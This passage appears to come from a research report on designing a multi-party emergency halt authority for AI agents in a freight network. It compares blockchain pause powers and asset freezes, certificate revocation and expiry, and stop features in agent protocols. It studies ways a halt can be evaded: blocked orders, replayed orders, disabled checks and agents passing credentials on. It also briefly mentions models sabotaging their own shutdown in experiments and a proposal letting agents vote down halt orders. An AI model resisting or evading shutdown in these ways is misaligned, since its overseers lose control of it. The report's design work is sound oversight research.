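- **Pause groups** can stop a contract but do little else. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, describe the lending service Liqwid, which gave its core team a "kill switch" needing one signature. It can halt part of the service within 5 to 15 minutes if price data fail. A separate guardian group can also pause the service, but needs four signatures.
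- **Security councils** have wider emergency powers, often including the power to replace a contract's code. The blockchain Arbitrum One has a council of twelve, elected by the holders of its token, and nine of them must sign.
- **Validators** can stop a whole blockchain by switching off their machines, or freeze one account by refusing its transactions. On Sui and Berachain, approving transactions takes validators with more than two thirds of the stake, the deposits that determine each validator's voting weight. Validators with a third of the stake can therefore stop everything by refusing together. They halt the chain by acting as a blocking group.

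### Validators who halted BNB Chain and froze money on Sui

At about 6 pm New York time on 6 October 2022, an attacker exploited a bug in a bridge belonging to BNB Chain, the blockchain associated with the exchange Binance. The Block's *BNB Chain resumes service after hacker siphons at least $100 million* reports that the attacker took 2 million BNB, worth about $560 million. Nobody had a key that could halt the chain. BNB Chain (2022) explained that its team contacted the validators one by one. The 44 validators, 26 of them active, were in different time zones, which delayed the halt.

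The chain still stopped that evening, as Fortune (2022) reported, so stopping it took less than six hours. According to Blockworks' *What It Takes to Halt a ‘Decentralized’ Blockchain Like Binance*, the halt limited the loss to about $100 million. It also stopped every other user's transactions, and Blockworks asked whether a blockchain was really decentralised if one company could persuade its validators to stop so quickly. The freight network could avoid part of the delay by alerting all seven keyholders at once.

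Validators on the Sui blockchain froze stolen funds without halting the chain. On 22 May 2025 an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui. The validators refused to process transactions from two of the attacker's addresses, which trapped $162 million, but the attacker got away with about $61 million.

Returning the trapped money was harder because the validators did not have the attacker's key, so they had to change the blockchain's software. Cetus asked for a vote on the change, and validators with 90.9% of the stake agreed, according to Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025). Elem and Talmon add that the foundation abstained to stay neutral, and that the money went to a wallet requiring four of six signatures. Jakobson, in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, compares the recovery with Ethereum's reversal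 of a theft in 2016, which split its community.

### A pause power that had expired

On 3 November 2025 an attacker exploited a rounding error in Balancer, an exchange made of smart contracts called pools, which ran on several blockchains. A monitoring firm's emergency controls responded within 20 minutes of the first alert, and a minute later every newer pool that Balancer could pause had stopped, according to Rekt's *Balancer*.

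The older pools could no longer be paused. Balancer had made each pool pausable only for a fixed period after its creation, so that users could be sure nobody could lock up their money later. FXStreet (2025) quotes Balancer's statement that many pools "were outside the pause window" and gives the loss as more than $120 million. Balancer's later review, which Elem and Talmon cite, put the theft at $94.8 million and the amount recovered or protected at $45.7 million.

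The attack also threatened exchanges that had copied Balancer's code. One of them, on Berachain, had roughly $12 million of users' money at risk, Bankless reports. Berachain's validators halted the whole blockchain about two hours after the attack began.

Balancer's time limit removed the danger of a hostile pause, but it depended on people finding any serious flaw within the first months. Elem and Talmon recommend ending a pause power only after the software has passed set tests, such as a formal proof of its correctness or a long period in which paid bug hunters find nothing critical. AI agents may never pass such tests, because companies keep replacing the models and tools the agents use, so the freight network's halt power should have no end date.

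Elem and Talmon also want emergency groups to seek a new mandate at regular intervals. That restrains the members, but a missed vote could leave the network in Balancer's position. The sitting keyholders should therefore keep their powers until successors take over.

### Arbitrum's Security Council

In April 2026 thieves stole about $292 million from Kelp DAO and moved part of it, 30,766 ether worth about $71 million, to Arbitrum One, a network that runs on top of Ethereum. Arbitrum's council froze this money at 11:26 pm New York time on Monday 20 April, according to The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*. The theft had happened over the weekend, so the freeze came one to three days later.

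Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains the method. In a single transaction, the council replaced the inbox with a version that could send messages in another account's name, moved the ether out of the thief's account, and restored the original inbox. The ether went to an address that only a vote of Arbitrum's token holders can unlock. The council did not use the thief's private key, and the same method would have worked on any other account.

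The council used the method again after the Binance theft of 29 October 2026. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) dates this freeze to the following day. The council froze 8,425 ether and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens, worth about $31 million at the prices Basis Desk gives, or half a per cent of what the thieves took.

Between these freezes, the council fixed a flaw that could have prevented Arbitrum's token holders from carrying out their decisions. According to the May notice, also titled *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council heard of the flaw at 00:24 London time on 22 May and finished the repair at 18:50 on 24 May, more than 66 hours later. The transaction was not ready to sign until 18:10 that day, so collecting the signatures and executing it took 40 minutes.

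The council had no reason to hurry in May, because a harmful message would have waited in a queue for seven days. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) reports that the council repaired a different fault in October 2025 in just over two hours from start to finish. But in May, preparing the right action took about a hundred times as long as getting at least nine people to approve it. The freight network can do much of that preparation in advance by writing and testing halt orders for each company and each type of agent.

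### Response times across many incidents

Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. They judged that an emergency power could have helped in 601 of them, and found 130 in which somebody used one. They could verify the timing and result for 52 of these cases. In the table, a small group means a fixed set of keyholders, and success is roughly the share of the money at risk that the action saved.

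| Who acted | Cases | Median time to contain | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group or single company | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Council or committee | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54.4% |
| General vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

The order of the times is believable, but the success column is easy to misread. General votes look best largely because they came last. On Sui, for instance, validators had already frozen the money before the vote decided what to do with it. Nine councils are also too few to show that a council saves more than a small group.

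These times probably understate how long groups take to respond, because they count from the first credible alert instead of the start of the attack and include only groups that acted. In 471 of the 601 suitable cases, nobody used an emergency power. *SoK* (2022), an earlier survey of attacks, reports worse results. Of 183 victims, 87 had a pause function, but only 51 of those used it within 48 hours, and only one within the first hour.

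Even half an hour is too slow for some attacks. *Temporarily Restricting Solidity Smart Contract Interactions* (2024) counts over $136 million lost in 2023 to attacks that took only a few transactions or blocks. A party that can act without other signers can still be too slow. Tether and Circle, which issue digital dollars, can each freeze their own currency alone, but in the Binance theft most of the money moved in about 20 minutes. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that Tether acted 37 minutes after the main transfers and Circle three minutes later. They still stopped about $1.8 billion, because the thieves had not yet exchanged it for something else.

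A single company thus took 37 minutes, and the typical committee takes perhaps an hour or so. To decide whether the difference is worth paying for, Elem and Talmon compare designs by their expected cost:

expected cost = C + sum over incident types of P × (T × D + B)

C is the permanent cost of trusting a few people with the power, P the probability of the incident, T the time needed to stop it, D the damage per minute and B the disruption caused by the stop. Suppose the freight network expects four incidents a year, each causing $2,000 of damage a minute. A committee that takes 75 minutes instead of 30 adds 45 × $2,000 = $90,000 to the damage from each incident, or $360,000 a year. The smaller, faster committee is worth having only if the companies value the extra risk of abuse at less than $360,000 a year.

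The formula treats B as a one-off shock, on the grounds that a three-hour pause is not three times as disruptive as a one-hour pause. For freight bookings, it would be nearly three times as disruptive, because the companies lose business every hour. The formula also leaves out stops ordered by mistake when there was no incident. Elem and Talmon describe B and C as aids to thinking that nobody can measure with confidence.

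### Easy to pause, hard to restart

Many of these systems make a stop easier to impose than to undo. Liqwid's core team can halt trading with one signature, and a third of Sui's stake is enough to block a transaction. Releasing the frozen Binance money on Arbitrum, by contrast, required a token holders' vote with at least 150 million tokens in favour. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that the vote passed this mark on 2 December, two days before voting closed. A further delay of at least 18 days follows, so Binance cannot receive the money until more than seven weeks after the freeze.

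The long delay protects against a hasty or corrupt release, but it kept the owner from selling while the price of ether fell by about 30% between early November and the vote. Idle freight agents would also cost more each day, so the companies should set a deadline for deciding whether to restart them.

A low threshold for pausing is safe only if a pause can do limited harm. Designers use several methods to limit it:

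Some emergency committees can stop part of a service without stopping the rest. The committee of the exchange Curve can stop the issue of new tokens but cannot block deposits or withdrawals. At the lending service Aave, guardians can pause a single market. In Elem and Talmon's sample, actions against particular accounts or functions took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 114 minutes for actions against whole services or blockchains. This is encouraging for a halt authority that wants to stop forty named agents and leave the rest running.

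**A group that can only pause a blockchain cannot steal money.** If it turns hostile, it can still lock money up. Arbitrum's council has a broader power, because it freezes accounts by rewriting the inbox, and nine dishonest members could rewrite it for their own benefit. This helps explain why nine of the twelve members must approve an emergency action, which also means that four can block one. If only five signatures were required, a separate power that could only freeze accounts would be safer than the council's present power.

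StakeWise, a service that lets people earn income from ether, had a seven-member emergency group. After the Balancer theft, the group destroyed stolen tokens in the thief's account and issued replacements to an account controlled by StakeWise's users, recovering $20.7 million. StakeWise then opened a vote on giving up this power. Doing so would remove the risk of abuse, but the group could no longer recover tokens this way after another theft.

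Sky (formerly MakerDAO), a protocol that issues a digital dollar, retired its emergency shutdown. Elem and Talmon attribute this to the risk of someone triggering it maliciously and to the huge effort of unwinding everyone's positions. If restarting takes that much work, a low threshold for stopping is dangerous even if the power itself is narrow.

### The dispute over freezing

Defenders of the freezes point to how much money they saved. Validators on Sui saved almost three quarters of what the thief took from Cetus, and Arbitrum's council kept $71 million from thieves linked to North Korea. In The Defiant's *Arbitrum Froze $70M of Stolen Funds. Was it Wrong?*, supporters argue that a system able to recover stolen money should do so. They add that the council's action did not affect ordinary users and that the council cannot spend the money without a vote.

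Opponents reply that a council able to freeze a thief's account could be made to freeze anyone's. People use blockchains partly because nobody is supposed to have that power. Yet Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchains that found working freeze functions in 16. Another 19 were judged able to add them with small changes.

The months after the Kelp freeze support the opponents' fear of coercion, though the pressure came through the courts. Before the freeze, the council had nothing that a creditor could ask a court to hold. On 1 May, a US court order barred the token holders from moving the frozen ether because people with earlier judgments against North Korea claimed it, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). The token holders later voted by 90.96% to release the ether to a relief fund for the victims. Bankless reports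 that the claimants mailed the order to council members, who could be personally liable if they disobeyed.

Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) describes a 1 December ruling in which a court in Abu Dhabi's financial centre gave those holding stolen Binance funds six weeks to hand them over. The proposal to return Arbitrum's share requires agreements protecting council members from legal claims.

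Fear of such claims can stop people from acting. *The Impact of Blockchain Governance on Network Scaling* (2026) includes an interview with someone who ran a node during an emergency on the Terra blockchain. In that person's memory, most validators went along with the plan of the foundation behind Terra, but some stepped out, partly because they worried about being sued for having too much control. This is only one account, but the worry is reasonable. The freight companies should promise in advance to cover the legal costs of any keyholder who signs or refuses in good faith.

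A freeze can also benefit the people who control it. World Liberty, a cryptocurrency project linked to the Trump family, froze the tokens of one of its investors, Justin Sun. White points out that Sun could then no longer vote with those tokens. If the freight network halts one company's agents, that company should still have a say in whether they restart.

Public opinion offers little guidance on emergency actions. Elem and Talmon ran a program that rates the tone of text on 271 posts about such actions. The average was +0.028 on a scale from −1 to 1, which they read as general acceptance, but a score so close to zero more likely reflects indifference or strong views that cancel out. The replies to Arbitrum's April notice are more useful. Most people who replied approved of the freeze, but several asked for written rules on when the council may act, who may request it and what it must publish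 afterwards. The council had acted with input from law enforcement, and one forum member complained that nobody had published any criteria.

### Where agents differ from smart contracts

A pause on a blockchain takes effect for every user because all the validators keep the same record. If a validator ignored the pause and processed a payment, the others would reject the result. The freight network's agents, by contrast, run on separate machines, each with its own records. A halt order has to reach every host, and the agents on any host that misses or ignores it keep running. The keyholders would need a confirmation from each host and a way to cut off any host that did not send one.

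The shared record also makes attacks visible. Balancer's monitoring firm could watch transactions that anyone can read, and every signer on a council can check the same evidence before acting. Agents' actions are recorded in private logs, which the shipping line might not want to show the regulator during an emergency. OpenAI took four days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended to trace it to its own agents. Elem and Talmon measure time from the first credible alert, so their figures leave out the period before it, which could be the longest part of an agent incident.

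Freezing an account is also simpler than stopping an agent, because a coin cannot be in two accounts at once, whereas an agent's program can run on many machines. Even so, money can still leave a frozen account. After the Balancer theft, the blockchain Sonic froze the suspected attacker's account within two hours, but the attacker signed permissions that let a second, unfrozen account collect the money. About 78.5% of the funds were lost. Similarly, if an agent has passed its passwords or unfinished tasks to another agent, the second agent can carry on after the first is halted, so a halt should also cancel the credentials the first agent was using.

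StakeWise could destroy stolen tokens and issue new ones, but the freight companies could not recall a message that somebody had already read or a container that had already sailed. A delay in halting agents therefore does more lasting harm than a delay in halting many smart contracts.

Finally, no committee can stop anything outside its system. Two days after the Binance theft, the thieves still held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, which have no issuer to freeze them. The freight network's halt authority would have the same limit if an agent could rent a machine from a provider that hadn't agreed to follow the authority's orders.

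## Stop orders compared with permits that expire

A halt order works only if it reaches the host. An attacker who cuts a host's network link, or floods the server that distributes the orders, can keep agents running even after all seven keyholders have signed. The freight network could instead give each host an expiring permit that the host must renew regularly. A host would stop its agents when its permit expired, so the signer could halt them by refusing to renew it. Cutting the host's link would also stop the agents, because the host could no longer renew its permit.

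The drawback of expiring permits is that agents may stop when nothing is wrong with them. If the signer's server breaks down or the keyholders cannot meet, permits run out across the network. An attacker can also disrupt freight without a key by keeping the signer offline.

Permits also change the signing threshold from the number of keyholders needed to stop the agents to the number needed to keep them running. Under a 5-of-7 rule for halt orders, five keyholders can stop the agents and three can prevent a stop. If the same rule applies to permits, any three can stop the agents by refusing to sign, as validators with a third of the stake can on Sui. A network that wants any three keyholders to be able to stop its agents can therefore choose 3-of-7 for halt orders or 5-of-7 for permits.

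### How long a refusal takes

Let L be the lifetime of a permit and r the time between renewals. Suppose permits last 60 minutes and each host renews every 20. A host that renews at 02:00 has a permit until 03:00, and at 02:20 it gets a new one that lasts until 03:20. If the signer begins refusing at 02:19, the host's permit has 41 minutes left. If the signer begins at 02:21, it has 59 minutes left. In general,

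L − r ≤ time until a refusal takes effect ≤ L,

which here means between 40 and 60 minutes. The same arithmetic applies if the signer breaks down. A failure just before a renewal leaves the host with L − r, so the network survives any outage of up to 40 minutes.

A shorter permit lifetime makes refusals take effect sooner but reduces the outage that the network can survive by the same amount. Renewing more often helps slightly: if hosts renewed hour-long permits every five minutes, the network would survive a 55-minute outage, and a refusal would still take effect within an hour. But no renewal schedule lets a network survive an hour without its signer and also stop its agents within half an hour by refusing permits. At $2,000 of damage a minute, the rate used in the earlier comparison of committees, a 60-minute delay would cost $120,000.

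DNS operators face the same choice for their signatures. *DNSSEC Operational Practices, Version 2* (Kolkman, 2012) starts from how long people need to notice and repair a fault, and warns that a signature lasting two days or less may expire over a weekend. Signing programs often check signatures at intervals and renew only those close to expiry. If a freight host checked every 5 minutes and renewed permits with less than 40 minutes left, the guaranteed margin before expiry would be 40 − 5 = 35 minutes. If hosts vary their timing at random to avoid all contacting the server at once, the margin also shrinks by the largest variation.

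Both methods depend on clocks. Kolkman describes dating a signature slightly before it is made, so that a receiver with a slow clock does not reject it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS April 2025* (2025) allows recorded times to be off by up to three minutes. An error that size would hardly matter for a 60-minute permit but could use up most of a five-minute one. A host also needs a source of time that an attacker cannot control, because setting the host's clock back an hour would keep a permit valid for an extra hour.

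### An online key with a time limit

Renewing a permit every 20 minutes means 72 renewals a day. Under a 4-of-7 rule, the keyholders would have to produce 288 signatures a day, many at night, and would soon approve requests without looking. Ceremonies like IANA's would be even slower because they take weeks to arrange. A program therefore has to do the signing, so its key must be online.

The keyholders can limit the online key's authority by signing a delegation, a statement that names the key and the date its authority ends. Hosts accept a permit only if a current delegation covers the key that signed it. The DNS root works this way. A quorum approves Verisign's ZSKs one quarter at a time. According to Verisign's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone ZSK Operator*, activating a ZSK takes at least three people with secret shares. After that, one trusted person and an automated process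 are enough to sign the root's records. Two sites do this independently, so a fault at one does not interrupt signing.

Suppose the freight keyholders sign a new delegation every Monday, and each lasts 14 days. The delay formula applies again, with L = 14 and r = 7. Someone who stole the online key could keep the agents running for 7 to 14 days after the keyholders stopped renewing its delegation. The thief could not appoint new keyholders or extend the delegation.

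The hosts have to enforce these limits themselves. Verisign lets its ZSK signatures last no more than 15 days, but a thief with the key could ignore that rule. A thief with the freight key could likewise sign a permit for ten years, so hosts should reject any permit that lasts more than 60 minutes or outlasts its delegation. On the DNS root, a stolen ZSK works only while the KSK's signature on the list of keys is valid. If Verisign discovered a theft and replaced the ZSK the same day, the thief could still show resolvers a copy of the old list until its signature expired, 11 to 21 days later. The thief would have more time with the signed lists for later in the quarter, which IANA keeps confidential.

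Whoever runs the permit server can also stop the whole network by switching it off, without stealing anything. Three servers run by different members would reduce this danger if each host needed permits from any two of them. One dishonest operator could then neither stop the agents nor keep them running. The threshold adds little delay because the servers sign automatically, without waiting for a person.

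The keyholders still have to send a halt order to make the servers refuse one company's agents, but the order has to reach only two of the three servers instead of hundreds of hosts.

### What a halt order must contain

A signature does not show which hosts or which week the keyholders had in mind, so the order itself has to include that information.

| Field | Example | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
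| Scope | The shipping line's agents 1 to 40 | An order meant for one company stops the others too |
| Sequence number | 9 | Somebody resends an old order and the hosts obey it |
| Start | 14 March, 03:10 UTC | Somebody uses an order signed in advance before it is due |
| Expiry | 14 March, 06:00 UTC | An order held up on the way stops agents long after the incident |
| Reason | Incident 31: agents breaking into outside systems | Somebody collects signatures for one incident and uses them in another |

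A replay attack resends a genuine message to repeat its effect. Suppose order 7 stopped the shipping line's agents in March and order 8 restarted them. In June, an attacker who kept a copy of order 7 sends it again, and its signature is still valid. A host that has recorded 8 as the highest order number rejects order 7 because its number is lower. The same rule prevents the attacker from resending order 8 to cancel a new halt, order 9. A host set up in June has no record of order 8, so it needs order 7's expiry time to recognise that the order is out of date.

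Numbering can also cause a host to reject a valid order. If order 11 stops the shipping line's agents and order 12 stops the broker's, a host that receives order 12 first would reject order 11 as old. The network can avoid this by listing every halt in force in each new order, so that the latest order replaces all earlier ones.

The companies must also decide what happens at 06:00 to agents that have already stopped. If the agents restart automatically, anyone who can block an extension of the halt can restart them. If they wait for a signed restart order, a disagreement among the keyholders could leave them idle for days. Waiting is safer when an attacker may still be active, but an automatic restart is better when the keyholders are more likely to deadlock.

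### Why browsers ignored failed checks

Web browsers have tested both methods on a far larger scale. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a statement in which a certificate authority ties a public key to the site's name. If somebody steals the site's private key, the authority can revoke the certificate, cancelling it before it expires. Like a halt order, a revocation works only if it reaches the receivers. For years, browsers used the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to check with the authority whether a certificate had been revoked.

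The authority did not always answer. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a blog post by a developer of Google's Chrome browser, explains that a browser that gets no answer can either reject the certificate (hard-fail) or accept it (soft-fail). Browser makers chose soft-fail because connections sometimes drop, and because hotel networks often require guests to log in on a secure page while blocking the OCSP server that could confirm the page's certificate. Hard-fail would also let an attacker make many websites unreachable by overloading one authority's server.

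But soft-failing made the check useless against the attackers it was meant to stop. To exploit a stolen certificate, an attacker usually has to intercept the victim's traffic, and anyone who can do that can also block the OCSP check. An earlier post, ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), compares these checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". An attacker who could not block the check could instead save an OCSP answer from before the revocation and replay it, because answers were usually valid for several days.

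Chrome's developers therefore began sending a list of important revocations through the browser's update system. An attacker has to keep blocking these updates from the moment of revocation, which is harder than blocking one check during an attack. Freight hosts could likewise fetch the latest halt order every minute, although an attacker who controlled a host's only network link could still block every attempt.

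The developers also asked authorities to give a reason for revoking each certificate, because most revocations were routine and did not need to go on the list. Two years later, ImperialViolet reported that this sorting had mostly not happened. An optional reason field on halt orders might stay empty too, so the keyholders' signing program should require a reason before it creates an order.

### From revocation to expiry

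The industry has since come to rely more on expiry. In April 2025, certificate authorities and browser makers voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a web certificate from 398 days to 47. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records that 25 authorities and all four participating browser makers voted in favour, while five authorities abstained. The limit is now 200 days and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029, according to Let's Encrypt's *Profiles*.

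One of the ballot's arguments is that revocation needs several parties to act. Certificate authorities do not always revoke bad certificates on time, even when the rules give them only 24 hours, and news of a revocation may not reach browsers. By contrast, the CA/Browser Forum calls the enforcement of expiry dates "incredibly reliable". It keeps revocation alongside expiry because a certificate with weeks left can still do harm.

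This reliability would not carry over fully to the freight network. A browser checks whether a website's certificate has expired, and the website cannot switch that check off. A freight host would check its own permit, and its owner would have a reason to disable the check because it loses business when the agents stop. The other companies should therefore check permits too. If the shipping line disabled the check on its hosts, the bank's hosts could still refuse requests from any agent that did not present a current permit. Outsiders could not check compliance with a halt order this way, because they cannot tell an agent that ignored the order from one that never received it.

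Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority that issues free certificates, switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. At its busiest that year, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). Let's Encrypt closed it partly because of cost but mainly to protect privacy, since each request told the authority which website someone at a particular IP address was visiting. It now publishes lists of revoked certificates instead. A permit server would likewise collect information about how many agents each company runs and when, which the shipping line might not want the bank to know.

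Website owners could also choose a stricter arrangement, in which the certificate itself required a recent OCSP answer to accompany it. *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, from ISRG, the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, says that only a very small percentage of subscribers requested this. It seems few owners wanted to risk their site going down to make revocation work. Let's Encrypt withdrew the option in May 2025.

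In January 2026, Let's Encrypt made certificates that last 160 hours, or just over six days, available to everyone. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, explains that revocation is unreliable, so a stolen key can remain useful until the certificate expires. The short certificates are optional because many site owners have not fully automated renewal. Let's Encrypt originally chose 90 days because it was short enough to encourage automation but long enough to renew by hand, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. The default lifetime will fall to 64 days on 10 February 2027 and to 45 days in 2028, according to its *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026).

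The table applies the delay formula to these lifetimes, with renewal after about two thirds of the lifetime, as Let's Encrypt advises. For the six-day certificate it uses the halfway point, when Certbot, a renewal program developed by the digital rights group EFF, replaces certificates lasting less than ten days (EFF, 2025).

| | Lifetime (L) | Renewal (r) | Refusal takes effect after | Outage survived |
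|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current default certificate | 90 days | 60 days | 30–90 days | 30 days |
| Default from February 2027 | 64 days | 43 days | 21–64 days | 21 days |
| Six-day certificate | 160 hours | 80 hours | 80–160 hours | 80 hours |
| Freight permit | 60 minutes | 20 minutes | 40–60 minutes | 40 minutes |

Even the six-day certificate expires far too slowly for an emergency stop, but its long validity is useful when the signer has a problem. On 8 May 2026, Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for 2 hours and 26 minutes because of a fault in some of the certificates it uses to sign others. According to VPN Central's *Let’s Encrypt Restores Certificate Issuance After Cross-Signed Root Incident*, existing certificates should have kept working until their normal expiry. The same interruption would have stopped every agent in the freight network for about an hour and a half, though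 none had done anything wrong.

### Stopping or continuing without an answer

A host that cannot reach the signer cannot distinguish a failed cable from an attacker blocking a halt. Suppose stopping the agents costs their owner $100 a minute, and letting them run in an emergency causes $2,000 of damage a minute. Stopping is then cheaper if the chance of an emergency is above 5%. Past outages are a poor guide to that chance. If hosts continue when they get no answer, an attacker has a reason to cut them off during an attack. If they stop, anyone who wants to disrupt freight has a reason to attack the permit servers, as Chrome's developers feared would happen to OCSP servers.

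Hosts can also stop in stages. After 20 minutes without a renewal, a freight host might finish the bookings in progress but start no new ones, then stop completely when its permit expired. At a chemical plant, when a permit expires, the equipment should move to a safe state and human operators should take control.

Combining stop orders with expiring permits reduces the risk of a long permit. Hosts that receive a stop order can halt within seconds, so only those cut off by an attacker or a fault depend on the permit expiring. To keep running through an interruption as long as the one at Let's Encrypt while renewing every 20 minutes, the freight network would need permits lasting 166 minutes. A host that had lost contact could then run for almost three hours after a stop order, but the rest would already have stopped.

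## Halt authority for AI agents: what exists and a worked design

The freight companies would have to build most of this themselves. The protocols that agents use in late 2026 let one program cancel a job it gave to another, and let a company cut off its own staff's agents, but no widely used protocol defines a halt key that several organisations share.

### What the agent protocols can stop

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard for passing work between agents built by different companies. Google first released it in April 2025, and the text of version 1.0 became final in March 2026 (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). A program that has given an agent a task can send a Cancel Task request. The agent's server then tries to stop the task, but under the standard, success "is not guaranteed". A2A has no operation that suspends an agent or stops all its tasks at once.

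To stop the shipping line's agents this way, the bank would have to list each agent's tasks, at most 100 at a time, and cancel them one by one, while other companies could still send new tasks. The bank would also need the shipping line's permission, because each agent's operator sets its access rules. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that the server checks those rules before it carries out a cancellation.

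An A2A agent can pause a task while it waits for a credential or a person's approval. The agent decides when to pause, so outsiders cannot use this feature to halt it.

A halt order must also identify the agents it covers. Every A2A agent publishes a card describing what it does and where to reach it, and its operator can sign the card. According to Ghumare, the signature protects the card from tampering but does not show whether the organisation behind it is trustworthy. A2A has no standard registry, so the freight network would need its own list of agents. The Agent Name Service, a proposed directory, would tie each agent's name to a certificate. Revoking the certificate would warn others not to trust the name, but the agent would keep running.

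A2A recommends that agents support credential revocation and leaves the method to their developers. One proposal would make revocation cascade, so that revoking an agent's authority would also revoke any authority it had passed on to others. The project had not merged this proposal by mid-2026, according to the online guide *A2A Protocol*.

Agents reach tools and data through another standard, the Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP. A program using MCP can cancel only requests it sent, and the server may ignore the cancellation if the request cannot be cancelled. For long-running jobs, the official MCP software kit for C# passes a cancellation signal to the tool, but the job stops only if the tool acts on it.

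The Model Context Protocol has an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, under which a company's identity provider, the service that handles staff logins, decides which tool servers each person's agents may use. An administrator can revoke that access from a single console, according to the protocol's documentation. However, InfoQ (2026) points out that this layer does not inspect traffic once it has issued an access token, so an agent with an hour left on its token might keep working for that hour. The protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived tokens, though one company controls them.

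The OpenID Foundation, which maintains common login standards, has a method for telling other organisations that a user's session has been revoked. One sender signs each notice, and the receiver decides how to respond. The freight network could use these notices to announce a halt, but they do not provide a quorum.

### Draft standards for a shared stop

Two proposals that individuals submitted to the IETF come closer. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone may submit and that expire after six months.

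The draft *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026) describes regional authorities that supervise agents. An authority would need signatures from several regions to shut down a whole fleet, such as every medium-risk agent in its region. The draft does not say how many, though it suggests that three out of five human reviewers approve risky changes to an agent's software. Medium-risk agents would check in every five minutes to renew a short-lived token and could work offline for an hour, while low-risk agents could stay offline indefinitely. Restarting would take a separate token. The draft was due to expire in July 2026.

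Howlett (2026), in *The Covenant*, defines three levels of stop:

- **Suspend** pauses an agent and preserves its work.
- **Terminate** ends the session, and the operator may start the agent again.
- **Halt** stops everything at once and blocks new copies until somebody signs an order to resume.

Each order names its scope, which must lie within the sender's authority. A root key signs the top-level orders, and several parties must authorise each use of it, though Howlett gives no threshold either. The draft's example order has no expiry date, so a deadlock among the keyholders could leave the agents idle indefinitely.

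Other drafts cover parts of the problem. *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026) would check every proposed action against current conditions, including whether a kill switch is on. *Agent Identity, Trust and Lifecycle Protocol (AITLP)* (Larsson, 2026) covers agents' identities and notes that no IETF working group has adopted it.

### The European Union's stop requirement

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

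This requirement does not apply yet. A law amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports, and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the Act's listed high-risk uses, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk AI embedded in products, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

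A stop button that one employee can press would meet Article 14's requirement. The article requires two people only when a system identifies somebody remotely by face or another bodily feature, in which case at least two must confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. It gives other companies no way to stop the system. Agents that book cargo space would probably fall outside the high-risk categories anyway, unlike a bank's system for judging people's creditworthiness. The freight network would therefore have to create its halt authority by contract.

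### Where to check a halt order

Somebody also has to decide which systems will check the order and enforce it. The table lists four candidates.

| Checkpoint | What it can do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent host | Stop the agent's program and refuse its actions | A host whose owner has disabled the check |
| Tool gateway | Reject the agent's requests to tools and other companies | Anything the agent does on its own machine |
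| Credential issuer | Refuse to renew the agent's access | Tokens it has already issued, and stolen passwords |
| Data centre | Switch off the machine or its network link | Copies of the agent running elsewhere |

The host can act most precisely because every action passes through it. Aylward would put the check in a component that runs in secure hardware and that the agent cannot modify. This component would intercept the agent's attempts to run code, use the network or change files.

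A tool gateway sits between agents and the services they call, so one gateway can cover many hosts. The 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol puts the request type in a header, which lets a gateway sort traffic without inspecting whole messages. The bank could use a gateway to reject every payment request from halted agents, whatever the shipping line had done to its own hosts. Halting agents at the data centre is the least selective option, since switching off a machine may also stop unrelated programs.

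The agent should never be the only checker of a halt order. Its model may misread the order, or an attacker may persuade it that the order is fake. An intruder who has taken over the agent can remove the check. The model may also sabotage its own shutdown, as some models did in the experiments described earlier.

Aylward would nevertheless let high-risk agents vote on a properly signed order that looked wrong, such as one to shut down a hospital. If more than 75% rejected it, the fleet would ignore the order, restrict itself to safe operations approved beforehand and alert the human reviewers. This could save lives if somebody had captured the authority. But in a fleet of forty agents, an attacker who controlled 31 could vote down a halt order, even though halt orders are meant to stop fleets that somebody has taken over. The restricted mode helps only if a component outside the agents enforces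 it.

Using several checkpoints reduces the chance that an order has no effect. If a host, a gateway and a credential issuer each independently fail to enforce an order 10% of the time, all three fail 0.1% of the time. But if the shipping line runs all three, its management can disable them all with one decision, so at least one should belong to a company that does not profit from the agents' work.

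### Licences for AI chips

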